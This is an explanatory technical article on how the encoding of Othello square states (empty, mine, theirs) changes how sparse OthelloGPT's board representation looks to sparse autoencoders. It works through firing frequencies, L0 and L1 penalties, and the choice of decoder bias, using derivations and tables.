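# How the encoding of Othello squares makes them look sparse or dense to a sparse autoencoder

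## Othello, OthelloGPT and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It takes a list of numbers recording that activity at one moment, called an activation vector, and rebuilds it as a constant plus a few learned directions. Training discourages it from using many directions at once. Researchers hope that each direction will then match one property of whatever the larger network is processing, and the method works best for properties that are usually absent. Whether a property is usually absent can depend on how it is encoded, as in the case of a single square on an Othello board.

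A square picked at random from a random position is empty about half of the time. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) reports that a constant guess of "empty" is wrong in 52.95% of cases, though a footnote in the same paper gives the error rate as 47%. "Occupied" is the complement of "empty", so the two labels carry the same information, but they can differ greatly in how many squares they apply to. After the first move of a game, 59 squares are empty and five are occupied. An autoencoder would need 59 directions to describe that position if it had one per square for "empty", but only five if it had one per square for "occupied". Near the end of the game, when most squares are occupied, the directions for "empty" give the shorter description.

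Both versions can rebuild the activation vector equally well. Let $e$ be 1 when the square is empty and 0 when it is not, let $v$ be the change in the activation vector when the square goes from occupied to empty, and let $b$ be the constant. Then

$$b + e\,v \;=\; (b+v) + (1-e)(-v).$$

The left side has a direction that is on when the square is empty, the right side has one that is on when the square is occupied, and the constant makes up the difference. This is ordinary algebra rather than a result from the literature. Both versions give the same reconstruction, but a penalty on activity gives a reason to prefer one of them.

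### The game and its three square values

Othello begins with two black and two white discs on the four centre squares of an 8×8 board. Black moves first. A player moves by placing one disc on an empty square. The move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line (horizontal, vertical or diagonal) between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then flip to the player's colour.

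Discs never leave the board, so after $t$ moves it holds exactly $4+t$ of them. A square goes from empty to occupied at most once, but the disc on it may change colour many times. The four centre squares are always occupied, so a constant can represent whether they are empty or occupied, without a learned direction.

Once colour is included, a square has three possible values: empty, a disc of the player to move ("mine"), or an opponent's disc ("theirs"). Labelling the discs black and white instead gives the same information to anyone who knows whose turn it is. But a black disc that nobody flips stays black, while it switches between "mine" and "theirs" each time the turn changes.

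### OthelloGPT and linear probes

Li and colleagues trained OthelloGPT, an 8-layer transformer (the type of network behind current language models), on lists of Othello moves. It receives each game as a sequence of tokens from a vocabulary of 60, one for each square on which a player can place a disc, and its only task is to predict a legal next move. Later work mostly uses the version trained on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves, which contain no strategy to learn. Although nobody gave the network the board or the rules, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. When the team removed every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, the error rate on games the network had not seen was still only 0.02%, so memory of past games does not explain its accuracy.

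At each move the network carries a vector of 512 numbers, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. If OthelloGPT keeps track of the board, it has to do so in these numbers. To look for it, researchers train a probe, which is a classifier that predicts some property from the activation vector $x$. A linear probe for one square computes

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wx),$$

where $W$ has three rows of 512 weights. Each row gives a score to one square value, and the softmax turns the three scores into probabilities. Since the scores are only weighted sums, a linear probe can succeed only where the property lies along directions in the activation space. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that such probes are almost perfectly accurate when the labels are mine and theirs rather than black and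 white.

The first layer's attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information from one token to another, copy out which squares players have already used. Nanda and colleagues also compared the direction in which these heads write "played" with the probe's direction for "empty". The average cosine similarity over the 60 playable squares was −0.862, where −1 would mean exactly opposite. So the network has close to a single axis with "empty" at one end and "played" at the other, and the geometry doesn't determine which end should count as "on".

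A probe is trained on labels that give the contents of every square in each training position. A sparse autoencoder has no labels and must find its directions from the activation vectors and its training loss, so the form of that loss matters.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The standard design comes from Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, who applied it to a one-layer language model. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, later trained autoencoders of this design, among others, on OthelloGPT's residual stream after the sixth layer. The autoencoder first subtracts a constant vector $b_d$, the decoder bias, from the activation vector. It multiplies the remainder by a matrix of encoder weights $W_e$, adds a second bias $b_e$, and sets every negative result to zero,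 an operation that goes by the name of ReLU:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x-b_d)+b_e\big).$$

Each entry $f_i$ is the activation of one latent, a unit of the autoencoder with its own learned direction $d_i$. The decoder adds up the directions in proportion to these activations and puts the constant back:

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i\,d_i, \qquad \lVert d_i\rVert_2 = 1.$$

Training then minimises the average over the data of

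$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i .$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, though Karvonen and colleagues omit the square in their standard loss. The second is the L1 penalty, weighted by $\lambda$. It is a plain sum of the activations because none of them is negative.

The directions must have unit length, because an autoencoder could otherwise lower the penalty arbitrarily by rescaling, as Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) point out in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*. Doubling every $d_i$ and halving every $f_i$ would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

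The decoder bias, by contrast, does not appear in the penalty, so whatever it represents adds nothing to the penalty. Bricken and colleagues start it at the geometric median of the data, roughly a typical activation vector, and then training adjusts it. If the bias comes to represent a square as empty, no latent needs to fire for that square until someone plays on it, and "empty" is the square's reference value. The bias could instead represent one of the other two values, and then a latent would have to fire when the square is empty, which would add to the penalty.

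Researchers usually want to keep L0, the number of latents active at a given position, small. L0 changes in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training, and Karvonen and colleagues describe the L1 penalty as a convex, tractable substitute. The substitute is imperfect because L1 penalizes the size of an activation as well as its presence, which pulls active latents below the values that would give the best reconstruction.

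TopK avoids this by removing the penalty. Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed keeping only the $k$ highest activations for each input and setting the others to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied the method to large language models. The main training loss is then just the squared error, and the researcher chooses L0 directly. When a ReLU comes first, as in the notation of *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026), $k$ is only an upper limit on L0, because fewer than $k$ latents may be positive. Gao and colleagues found that adding the ReLU made no visible difference to their training curves, because the $k$ largest values were almost always positive.

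A fixed $k$ is an awkward fit for Othello because the number of discs grows with every move. BatchTopK relaxes this limit by taking a batch of $n$ inputs and keeping the $n\times k$ largest activations across all of them, so some inputs can use more latents than others. *Priors in Time* (2025) describes BatchTopK as constraining only the mean number of active latents over the batch, whereas TopK fixes the number for every sample. One BatchTopK autoencoder that Bussmann and colleagues trained on a language model's activations used a single latent for some inputs and more than 80 for others. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison across the batch, so the result for one input no longer depends on the other inputs.

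### Why the sign matters

None of these designs permits a negative activation. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) shows that ReLU, TopK and a third rule, JumpReLU (which zeroes everything below a threshold), each amount to one step of a standard optimisation method for sparse coding. An L1 penalty gives a shifted ReLU, an L0 penalty gives JumpReLU, and a hard cap of $k$ gives TopK. The restriction comes from the derivations, which all require activations to be at least zero.

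The condition matters for a variable with two sides. Suppose that OthelloGPT represents the colour on a square along one axis $m$, adding $+m$ for mine, $-m$ for theirs and nothing for empty. A single signed number would describe this completely. A non-negative latent with direction $m$ can produce only the first case, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that a standard autoencoder must assign two latents to such an axis, pointing in opposite directions. That is true if the bias stays in the middle. But the bias can move. Writing $s$ for the signed value, which is $+1$, $0$ or $-1$,

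$$b + s\,m = (b-m) + (s+1)\,m,$$

and $s+1$ takes the values 2, 1 and 0, none of them negative. One latent is then enough. The price is that it fires for two of the three square values, empty and mine, and fires twice as strongly for mine. (This alternative is again plain algebra; Zhu and colleagues do not discuss it.) Non-negativity therefore leaves a choice between two latents that are each on less often and one that is on more often, and the sparsity rule has a say in which is cheaper.

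One can also drop the condition. Zhu and colleagues keep the $k$ largest-magnitude activations, whatever their sign, and report lower reconstruction error than TopK and JumpReLU at most of the sparsity levels they tried on four language models. One of their latents is positive for "man" and negative for "woman". Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, built a different kind of signed latent and calculated that if a fraction $p$ of the properties come in exactly opposite pairs, an autoencoder needs only $1-p/2$ times as many latents. In a synthetic test with signed axes, their autoencoder matched a conventional one of twice the width.

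In their results on real language models, many of the signed latents fired in both directions, but a blinded audit rarely identified opposite meanings for the two sides. It is more reasonable to expect opposite meanings in Othello, because "mine" and "theirs" are opposites by the rules of the game.

### Three meanings of "sparse"

Discussions of sparse autoencoders use the word for at least three quantities, and on an Othello board they come apart.

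One measure of sparsity is how often a single indicator or latent fires, meaning the share of positions at which it is on. Bricken and colleagues call this feature density and use it to judge their autoencoders. In one of their runs, the latents that mostly made sense to a human reader clustered around a density of $10^{-5}$, or one token in 100,000. An "empty" indicator that is on 47% of the time fires tens of thousands of times as often, and an "occupied" indicator is no sparser by the standards of a language model.

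L0 is the number of latents active at a given position. Its average over positions equals the sum of all the latents' firing frequencies, so the average can be low even if a few latents fire constantly. L0 can also be high when every latent fires rarely, if there are enough latents.

The L1 penalty, $\lambda\sum_i f_i$, also depends on how large the activations are. Because the directions have unit length, a latent's activation is the distance it moves the reconstruction. A latent that fires rarely but strongly can add more to the penalty on average than one that fires often but weakly.

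To see the three separate, give each square three one-hot indicators, $E$ for empty, $M$ for mine and $T$ for theirs, of which exactly one is 1, and let each have its own latent. Then 64 latents are on at every position of every game. Now let the bias represent "empty" and remove the latents for it. With $u_E$, $u_M$ and $u_T$ for the three original contributions to the activation vector, the description of one square changes as follows:

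$$b + E\,u_E + M\,u_M + T\,u_T = (b+u_E) + M\,(u_M-u_E) + T\,(u_T-u_E).$$

The latents for mine and theirs fire exactly as often as before. L0 drops from 64 to the number of discs on the board, which is five after the first move. The L1 penalty could rise or fall, because the two remaining contributions are now measured from the empty state and their lengths change. The activation vector stays the same throughout. So before asking whether a square value is sparse, one has to ask which of the three quantities (firing frequency, L0 or the L1 penalty) a change of encoding alters, and by how much.

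## How often each square value is on under different encodings

After $n$ moves, the board has $n+4$ discs and $60-n$ empty squares, whichever moves the players choose. Passes don't change this, because a player who passes adds no disc. *Othello is Solved* (2023), a paper on the outcome of perfect play, counts 2,958,551 different positions with 50 empty squares, and all of them have 14 discs.

OthelloGPT can read up to 59 moves, so the positions of interest are those after moves 1 to 59. On average, these positions have 34 discs and 30 empty squares, so "empty" is on for 30/64, or 46.9%, of squares. If the discs divide evenly between the players, "mine" and "theirs" are each on for 17/64, or 26.6%. These percentages are calculated from the rules rather than measured.

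It also explains the two conflicting figures in Li and colleagues. A constant guess of "empty" should be wrong at 34/64, or 53.1%, of squares, close to the 52.95% in their main text. The 47% in their footnote must then be the share of correct guesses, not the error rate. The small shortfall from 53.1% would be expected if a few games end before the board is full, since those games contribute fewer late positions.

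### Frequencies by move number

The averages hide a large change over the game. The last column below again assumes an even division of the discs.

| Moves played | Discs | Empty squares | "Empty" is on at | "Mine" and "theirs" are each on at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 59 | 92.2% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 14 | 50 | 78.1% | 10.9% |
| 20 | 24 | 40 | 62.5% | 18.8% |
| 30 | 34 | 30 | 46.9% | 26.6% |
| 40 | 44 | 20 | 31.3% | 34.4% |
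| 50 | 54 | 10 | 15.6% | 42.2% |
| 59 | 63 | 1 | 1.6% | 49.2% |

The division is slightly uneven, because the opponent has always just moved (unless someone passed). A move that flips $f$ discs gives the player who made it $f+1$ more discs and takes $f$ from the other player. The turn then changes, and the discs of the player who just moved become "theirs". After the first move of the game, for example, the player to move has one disc and the opponent has four. If "theirs" exceeds "mine" by $g$ before a move, it exceeds it by $1+2f-g$ afterwards. The gap stays roughly steady from one move to the next only if $g$ is about $f+\tfrac12$, so "theirs" should be the more frequent value throughout the game.

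*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) studies how OthelloGPT's activations respond to legal and illegal moves. One experiment used 1,000 positions in which the next move flips exactly one disc, with 40 positions for each number of moves from 10 to 34. On average, that move left about 12 of the mover's discs, 13 of the opponent's discs and 37 empty squares unchanged. The other two squares were where the new disc was placed and where a disc flipped.

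Before the move, the average board had 11.9 discs of the player to move, 14.1 of the opponent's and 38 empty squares. The total of 26 discs only confirms that the bookkeeping is right, since a board always has $n+4$ discs after $n$ moves and the average here was 22 moves. The rules do not fix the split between the players, so it is more informative that 54% of the discs were the opponent's ("theirs"). The gap of about 2.1 discs would stay steady if a typical move flipped about 1.6.

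The gap after the move was only 0.9 because Cao and colleagues selected moves that flip a single disc, which change the balance less than average. They also left out positions close to a pass and required another legal move that did not affect the flipped disc. The 54% is therefore a rough guide to ordinary random play in the first half of the game, and an even split remains a reasonable approximation.

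### L0 under five encodings

Suppose an autoencoder has one latent for each indicator in an encoding, and each latent is on exactly when its indicator is. L0 is then the number of indicators that are on.

| Encoding of each square | Latents | L0 after $n$ moves | L0 after move 1 and move 59 | Mean L0 | Mean firing frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, mine and theirs | 192 | 64 | 64 and 64 | 64 | 33.3% |
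| Mine and theirs, with empty as reference value | 128 | $n+4$ | 5 and 63 | 34 | 26.6% |
| Empty and mine, with theirs as reference value | 128 | 64 minus the number of "theirs" | 60 and about 32 | about 47 | about 37% |
| Occupied, plus a mine/theirs axis split into two latents | 192 | $2(n+4)$ | 10 and 126 | 68 | 35.4% |
| Empty, plus the same split axis | 192 | 64 | 64 and 64 | 64 | 33.3% |

The first two lists have both been used to score autoencoders. Karvonen and colleagues use 128 properties, leaving out "empty". Cao and colleagues define 192, one for each combination of square and value (mine, blank or theirs), but they mask the 64 blank ones. Only the other 128 can add to their coverage score, which is the average, over all 192 properties, of how well the best single latent matches each one.

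With a reference value, L0 is 64 minus the number of squares that have that value, so using the most common value as the reference gives the lowest L0. Over a whole game, the most common value is "empty", and using it instead of "theirs" reduces the number of active latents by about 13 per position. If the 54% share of "theirs" held throughout the game, the mean L0 would be about 46 with "theirs" as the reference and about 48 with "mine".

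From move 39 onwards, if the discs are evenly divided, each player has more discs than there are empty squares, so using a player's colour as the reference would require fewer active features. But the decoder bias is constant throughout the game, so the reference cannot change partway through. "Empty" is still the better reference overall because it avoids more activations in the first two thirds of the game than it adds in the last third.

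Two of the encodings include an axis, even though "mine" and "theirs" together already determine whether a square is occupied, because a network may store occupancy and colour separately. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) trained an OthelloGPT probe that describes a square's contents with only two numbers. The main axis of the probe's code separates empty from occupied squares, and the other separates the current player's discs from the opponent's.

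Relative to an empty square, a disc adds $o+m$ to the activation vector if it is mine and $o-m$ if it is theirs, where $o$ represents the square being occupied and $\pm m$ represents the disc's colour. An autoencoder can learn these two sums as its directions, and it then needs one active latent per disc. If it instead learns $o$, $m$ and $-m$ separately, it needs two per disc, and mean L0 doubles from 34 to 68 for the same boards and activation vectors.

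If the encoding has a latent for "empty" instead of "occupied", $o$ goes into the bias and the "empty" latent subtracts it. Exactly one latent per square is then on, the same one as with three one-hot indicators. The only difference from the one-hot encoding is that the directions for mine and theirs are exact opposites.

The figure of 68 slightly overstates the average L0 for "occupied", because the four centre squares are occupied in every position and the bias can replace their four "occupied" latents. L0 is then $2n+4$, which averages exactly 64 over a full game. So with a separate colour axis, "occupied" and "empty" have the same average L0, although after the first move their L0 values are 6 and 64 respectively.

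### Frequencies by square

The four centre squares are never empty, so all 30 empty squares in the average position are among the other 60. Each of those 60 squares is therefore empty in exactly half of all positions on average, and "mine" and "theirs" take about a quarter each. A centre square is "mine" in about half of positions and "theirs" in the rest. Averaging over all 64 squares gives the overall figure of 47% for "empty".

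How often a playable square is empty depends on when it is filled. A square filled on move $k$ is empty in $k-1$ of the 59 positions, so a square filled on move $k$ on average is empty $(k-1)/59$ of the time. Every new disc must be placed next to an opponent's disc, so the 12 squares around the centre can be filled early, while edge squares can't be filled until play reaches the ring next to them. A corner can be filled only after an opponent's disc occupies one of its three neighbours.

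If players choose at random among their legal moves, occupancy rates after the first two moves are easy to calculate exactly. After one move, each of the four opening squares is occupied in 25% of games. After two moves, six more squares are each occupied in one sixth of games, and the remaining 50 playable squares are always empty. The ten squares in use are all in the ring around the centre.

Two hypothetical extremes give an idea of the range over the whole game. In one, all playable squares are equally likely to fill at any time. In the other, the board fills one ring at a time, from the inside out.

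| Squares | Number | "Empty" if order is random | "Empty" if rings fill in order | Each colour if rings fill in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 4 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Ring around the centre | 12 | 50% | 9.3% | 45.3% |
| Next ring | 20 | 50% | 36.4% | 31.8% |
| Edge, including corners | 28 | 50% | 77.1% | 11.4% |

Nobody seems to have published the real square-by-square frequencies for random play. The closest figure comes from Nanda and colleagues, who used 60,000 training games to find the most common value of each square at each move. Always guessing that value was right 61.8% of the time.

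That baseline is about a third of the way between two figures that follow from the counts. The lower figure is 55.5%, the accuracy of someone who knew only the move number and guessed "empty" up to move 38 and one of the colours afterwards. The higher figure is 73.4%, the accuracy if the squares always filled in the same order, so that the guesser knew which ones were empty and only had to guess the colours. The order in which squares fill under random play is therefore partly predictable but far from fixed, though some of the gain over 55.5% may come from colour rather than order, since "theirs" is more common than "mine".

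Replaying random games would give the exact frequencies, but the public collection that Cao and colleagues examined is not a balanced sample. They found that the moves in its 990,623 random games were consistent with a uniform choice among the legal ones, but the file was in alphabetical order and had been cut off at a size limit, so one of the four openings accounts for 10.78% of the games instead of 25%. They warn that this imbalance can skew averages for individual squares. Averaging each square with its mirror images across the two long diagonals and its image under a half-turn would correct the imbalance, because these symmetries turn each opening into the others. The data would still lack games that end early, since every game in the collection has exactly 60 moves.

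These differences affect which reference value is best, because the bias can represent each square separately. If the two colours are equally common, "empty" is the most common value only on squares that are empty in more than a third of positions, which means those that fill on move 21 or later on average. On squares that fill earlier, such as the centre, a colour is the better reference. With "mine" as the reference for the centre squares, their latents have to fire only for "theirs", which lowers mean L0 for the whole board from 34 to about 32. Doing the same for the 12 squares around the centre would lower it to about 28 if the board filled strictly ring by ring.

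### Absolute and player-relative colour

Replacing "mine" and "theirs" with "black" and "white" does not change these totals. With "empty" as the reference value, every disc still turns on exactly one indicator, so L0 is the same under both encodings at every position. When Black is to move, the "mine" indicators become "black" and the "theirs" indicators become "white", and the reverse holds when White is to move.

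The two labellings do differ in which positions they group together, as the four possible cases for one disc show:

| | Black to move | White to move |
|---|---|---|
| Black disc | mine | theirs |
| White disc | theirs | mine |

An indicator for "black" covers the two cases in the top row, and one for "mine" covers the top left and bottom right. Each covers about half of the positions in which the square is occupied, so the two fire about equally often.

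A disc in a corner can never be flipped, because the opponent can't place discs on both sides of it. If Black takes a corner on move 41 and nobody passes, "black" is on for that square in all 19 positions after moves 41 through 59, but "theirs" and "mine" alternate at every move, with "theirs" on in 10 of those positions and "mine" in 9.

Passes make it harder to translate between the labellings. Nanda and colleagues decide which colour is "mine" by whether the move number is odd or even, but after a pass the same player moves twice in a row and the rule is wrong. The move lists do not mark passes, so Cao and colleagues replay each game to find out whose turn it is. Getting the turn wrong swaps the two labels on the whole board and again leaves L0 unchanged.

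The difference between the labellings also disappears if the data contain only one player's turns. Karvonen and colleagues took activations only at the token just before White's move, where "white" always means "mine" and "black" always means "theirs". Their data therefore cannot show whether a latent follows a disc's colour or its owner relative to the turn. The average of 34 discs is unchanged, since the odd move numbers from 1 to 59 also average 30.

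### Splitting the indicators by turn

One can also give each combination of disc color and player to move its own indicator, such as "black disc on this square, with Black to move". Splitting "mine" and "theirs" by turn produces the same four indicators per square as splitting "black" and "white" by turn. The board then has 256 indicators instead of 128, and each is on about half as often, at roughly 13.3% of positions instead of 26.6%. Each disc still turns on exactly one indicator, so L0 remains 34.

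A low firing frequency therefore does not imply a low L0. The mean firing frequency is L0 divided by the number of latents, so splitting latents into more specific ones can lower it without reducing how many are on in any position. One encoding can even have a lower firing frequency than another but a higher L0. Splitting all three one-hot indicators by turn gives 384 latents with a mean firing frequency of 16.7% and an L0 of 64. The plain "mine" and "theirs" latents fire more often, at 26.6%, but their L0 is only 34.

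The splitting can go much further, with separate latents for "mine" and "theirs" on each square at each of the 59 move numbers. That would take 7,552 latents, which would fit in the autoencoders that Cao and colleagues compared, with 8,192 latents each. Each latent would be on at no more than 1.7% of positions, and at 0.45% on average. An average position would still need 34 active latents, although the description would look very sparse if judged only by how often each latent fires.

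Lowering L0 requires a different kind of change, such as a better reference value or latents that each cover several squares. Using one latent for each complete position would reduce L0 to 1, but the positions after ten moves alone would require nearly three million latents, even counting mirror images and rotations only once.

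## What L1 and TopK training charge for each encoding

The encoding with the lowest L0 doesn't necessarily have the lowest training loss. An L1 penalty depends on the size of activations rather than their number, and TopK allows up to $k$ active latents without penalizing how many are used within that limit.

Results without a citation are derived here from the two training losses, not taken from published work. The derivations assume that each square adds its own contribution to the activation vector and that the contributions of different squares are perpendicular. They also assume that the encoder can switch a latent on at exactly the right positions and that training finds the best solution. Until merged latents are introduced, each latent concerns only one square. The loss then splits into 64 separate parts, so studying one square is enough.

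### One yes/no variable

Suppose a variable is on in a fraction $p$ of positions and shifts the activation vector by a distance $a$ when it is on. If the bias represents "off", a latent has to fire with activation $a$ whenever the variable is on, so its average L1 penalty, leaving out the factor $\lambda$, is $pa$. If we instead move the bias by a distance $a$ so that it represents "on", and reverse the latent's direction, the latent fires when the variable is off and its average penalty is $(1-p)a$. The penalty is therefore smaller when the latent represents the rarer state.

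Putting the bias between the two states, with a latent on either side, doesn't lower the L1 penalty. If the bias lies at a distance $\beta$ from the "off" point, the average penalty is $p(a-\beta)+(1-p)\beta$. This is linear in $\beta$, so the minimum is at one of the two states, unless $p$ is one half, in which case the penalty is the same at every point between them.

For a square that is empty 47% of the time, an "empty" latent adds an average of $0.47a$ to the L1 penalty, and an "occupied" latent adds $0.53a$. This small difference comes from the four centre squares, which need neither latent. Averaged over the other 60 squares, the two penalties are equal, so the better polarity for each square depends on how early it fills.

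### Shrinkage and the survival threshold

These costs assume perfect reconstruction, but training accepts some error in exchange for smaller activations. Let $f$ be the latent's activation when the variable is on. With squared error, the average loss is

$$p\left[(a-\beta-f)^2+\lambda f\right]+(1-p)\,\beta^2 .$$

For a given bias, setting the derivative with respect to $f$ to zero gives

$$f=a-\beta-\tfrac{\lambda}{2},$$

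so the reconstruction falls short by $\lambda/2$ whenever the variable is on. Setting the derivative with respect to $\beta$ to zero gives $(1-p)\beta=p(a-\beta-f)$. The bracket on the right is the shortfall $\lambda/2$, and therefore

$$\beta=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\lambda}{2},\qquad f=a-\frac{\lambda}{2(1-p)} .$$

The activation is positive only if $\lambda<2a(1-p)$. Above that threshold the latent never fires, and the autoencoder does best by setting the bias to the mean, $pa$. Without the latent the loss is $p(1-p)a^2$, and the latent lowers it by $p(1-p)f^2$, which confirms the result.

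The table gives the results for four frequencies.

| $p$ | Example | L1 cost | L1 cost with polarity flipped | Latent survives if $\lambda$ is below | Activation lost | Activation left at $\lambda=0.5a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | "Mine" on an average square | $0.27a$ | $0.73a$ | $1.46a$ | $0.68\lambda$ | $0.66a$ |
| 0.47 | "Empty" on an average square | $0.47a$ | $0.53a$ | $1.06a$ | $0.94\lambda$ | $0.53a$ |
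| 0.53 | "Occupied" on an average square | $0.53a$ | $0.47a$ | $0.94a$ | $1.06\lambda$ | $0.47a$ |
| 0.90 | "Occupied" next to the centre, if rings fill in order | $0.90a$ | $0.10a$ | $0.20a$ | $5.00\lambda$ | none |

A latent that is on 90% of the time disappears at a penalty that barely affects one that is on 27% of the time. The flipped latent carries the same information but is on only 10% of the time, so it survives penalties up to $1.8a$.

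In *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (2024), Wright and Sharkey solve the same one-variable problem without the bias. In the notation used here, they find that the activation shrinks by $\lambda/2$ regardless of frequency. The result above approaches theirs when $p$ is small. For larger $p$, the bias moves towards the "on" state and supplies part of the reconstruction that the latent would otherwise supply, because there are fewer "off" positions where this shift causes an error.

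Wright and Sharkey tested their prediction on Pythia-70m, a small language model. They removed the penalty, retrained the decoder with a scaling factor for each latent, and measured how much each activation had to grow. Contrary to their prediction, more frequent latents needed more correction, with a correlation of 0.79 between the logarithm of frequency and the scaling factor. A free bias would produce the same trend, but too weakly to explain this result. The average latent in their autoencoders was on for 4% of tokens or less, and at 4% the factor $1/(1-p)$ is only 1.04. The factor is large enough to matter on an Othello board, where it is 1.37 for a latent that is on 27% of the time and 2.13 for one that is on 53% of the time.

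Karvonen and colleagues measured shrinkage by finding the factor that best rescales an autoencoder's reconstructions, where 1 means no shrinkage. The factor was about 0.80 for Othello and 0.98 for chess. They suggest that the models or the data may explain the difference. Frequency may play a part, because at most 32 chess pieces are spread over 768 combinations of piece and square, so the average indicator is on no more than about 4% of the time. But the formula predicts only about a third more shrinkage at 27% than at 4%, and the measured shrinkage is about ten times as large for Othello as for chess, so most of the difference must have another cause.

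The formula is also not exact for their autoencoders, because their standard loss uses the length of the error vector rather than its square. At a position with total error $R$, a penalty $\lambda$ in that loss has the same effect on an active latent as a penalty of $2\lambda R$ with squared error. Latents therefore shrink more at positions that the autoencoder reconstructs badly. If $N$ latents are active and the error they cannot remove has length $R_0$, then $R=R_0/\sqrt{1-N\lambda^2}$, as long as $N\lambda^2$ is below 1 and no activation reaches zero. At $\lambda=0.1$ with one latent per disc, each latent would shrink 1.6 times as much after move 59 as after move 1.

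Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues proposed a way around shrinkage in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). A gated autoencoder computes which latents fire and how strongly they fire separately, and the L1 penalty applies only to the first computation. Training also includes an extra reconstruction term that treats the decoder, including its bias, as fixed. In the one-variable problem, this removes the pressure on the bias to drift, and the threshold becomes $\lambda<2a$ for every frequency. A gated autoencoder should therefore drop fewer dense latents than a standard one, but the pressure to flip them to the polarity with the lower penalty is also weaker.

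### Three square values

Once colour is included, the three possible contributions of a square, $u_E$, $u_M$ and $u_T$, are the corners of a triangle (or three points on a line), and the bias supplies a fourth point $b$ in the same plane. Give each value its own latent, pointing from $b$ to the corresponding corner. The activation is then the distance to that corner, and the average L1 cost is

$$p_E\lVert u_E-b\rVert+p_M\lVert u_M-b\rVert+p_T\lVert u_T-b\rVert .$$

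No other set of latents can do better for a single square. The active latents' contributions must add up to the vector from $b$ to the correct corner, so their total length is at least the length of that vector. The best bias is therefore the weighted geometric median of the corners, which is the point that minimises the frequency-weighted sum of distances to them.

One can find this point by thinking of forces. Each corner pulls the bias towards itself with a force equal to its frequency, however far away it is. If the bias sits exactly at the "empty" corner, it stays there as long as the combined pull of the other two corners is no greater than $p_E$. Let mine and theirs be equally frequent, so that each pulls with force $(1-p_E)/2$, and let $\theta$ be the angle between them as seen from "empty". The parts of the two forces that point sideways cancel, leaving a combined pull of $(1-p_E)\cos(\theta/2)$.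 "Empty" is thus the reference value when

$$p_E\;\geq\;\frac{\cos(\theta/2)}{1+\cos(\theta/2)} .$$

The distances between the corners do not appear in this condition, only the angle.

| Angle between mine and theirs, seen from "empty" | "Empty" is the reference value if its frequency is at least |
|---|---|
| 60° (equilateral triangle) | 46.4% |
| 90° | 41.4% |
| 120° | 33.3% |
| 180° ("empty" halfway along a straight line) | 0% |

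Three one-hot contributions of equal length form an equilateral triangle if they are perpendicular to each other. The board-wide average of 46.9% is only half a percentage point above the threshold for this case, and the 50% average for the 60 playable squares is further above it. But each square has its own frequency, and many are likely to fall on either side of the threshold.

When "empty" is too rare to be the reference, and mine and theirs are equally frequent and equally far from "empty", the best bias for L1 lies inside the triangle. Neither colour's corner is optimal, because moving the bias from there towards the other two corners always lowers the L1 penalty. The square then needs three latents, exactly one of which is active at each position. For example, in an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1, a square that is empty 25% of the time has an average L1 penalty of 0.75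 with "empty" as the reference and 0.625 with either colour. The best bias inside the triangle lowers the penalty to 0.57 but raises L0 for the square from 0.625 with a colour as the reference to 1, so L1 and L0 favour different encodings.

A positive $\lambda$ has little effect on which value becomes the reference. With squared error, a value at distance $r$ from the bias adds $r^2$ to the loss if $r$ is below $\lambda/2$, because no latent fires, and $\lambda r-\lambda^2/4$ if it is above. This is the Huber loss, which statisticians use to limit the influence of outliers. The best bias is close to the geometric median when $\lambda$ is small, and it is the mean when $\lambda$ is so large that no latent fires for any value. In between, the condition for "empty" to be the reference stays the same, except that the angle is measured from the bias, which has moved slightly off the corner.

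Bricken and colleagues also start their decoder bias at a geometric median, but they take the median of whole activation vectors. When many squares vary at once, most activation vectors lie at a similar distance from the centre of the data, so this median is close to the mean. At the mean, no square has a reference value, so an autoencoder that starts there has to learn the reference values during training.

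### Two axes or one latent per value

If a network stores occupancy and colour along separate axes $o$ and $m$, copying those axes takes twice as many active latents per disc as learning the sums $o+m$ (mine) and $o-m$ (theirs) directly. The L1 costs per disc are

$$\text{separate axes: }\lVert o\rVert+\lVert m\rVert,\qquad \text{direct latents: }\lVert o\pm m\rVert .$$

By the triangle inequality, the L1 penalty for direct latents is never larger than the penalty for separate axes. If $o$ and $m$ are perpendicular unit vectors, the penalty is 2 for separate axes and $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ for direct latents. L1 and TopK therefore both favour direct latents for mine and theirs, even if the network represents occupancy and colour separately.

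A direct latent's advantage in L1 over separate axes is largest when the axes are equally long. If one axis is ten times as long as the other, the L1 penalty for separate axes is only 9% higher, though they still use twice as many latents. Karvonen and colleagues also trained autoencoders with a penalty that starts as L1 and gradually becomes more like a count of active latents. They replace each activation $f_i$ in the penalty with $f_i^{\,s}$ and lower $s$ from 1 to 0.2 during training. At $s=0.2$, two latents of length 1 still have a total penalty of 2, while a single latent of length 1.41 has a penalty of 1.07. This should push harder towards direct latents than ordinary L1 does.

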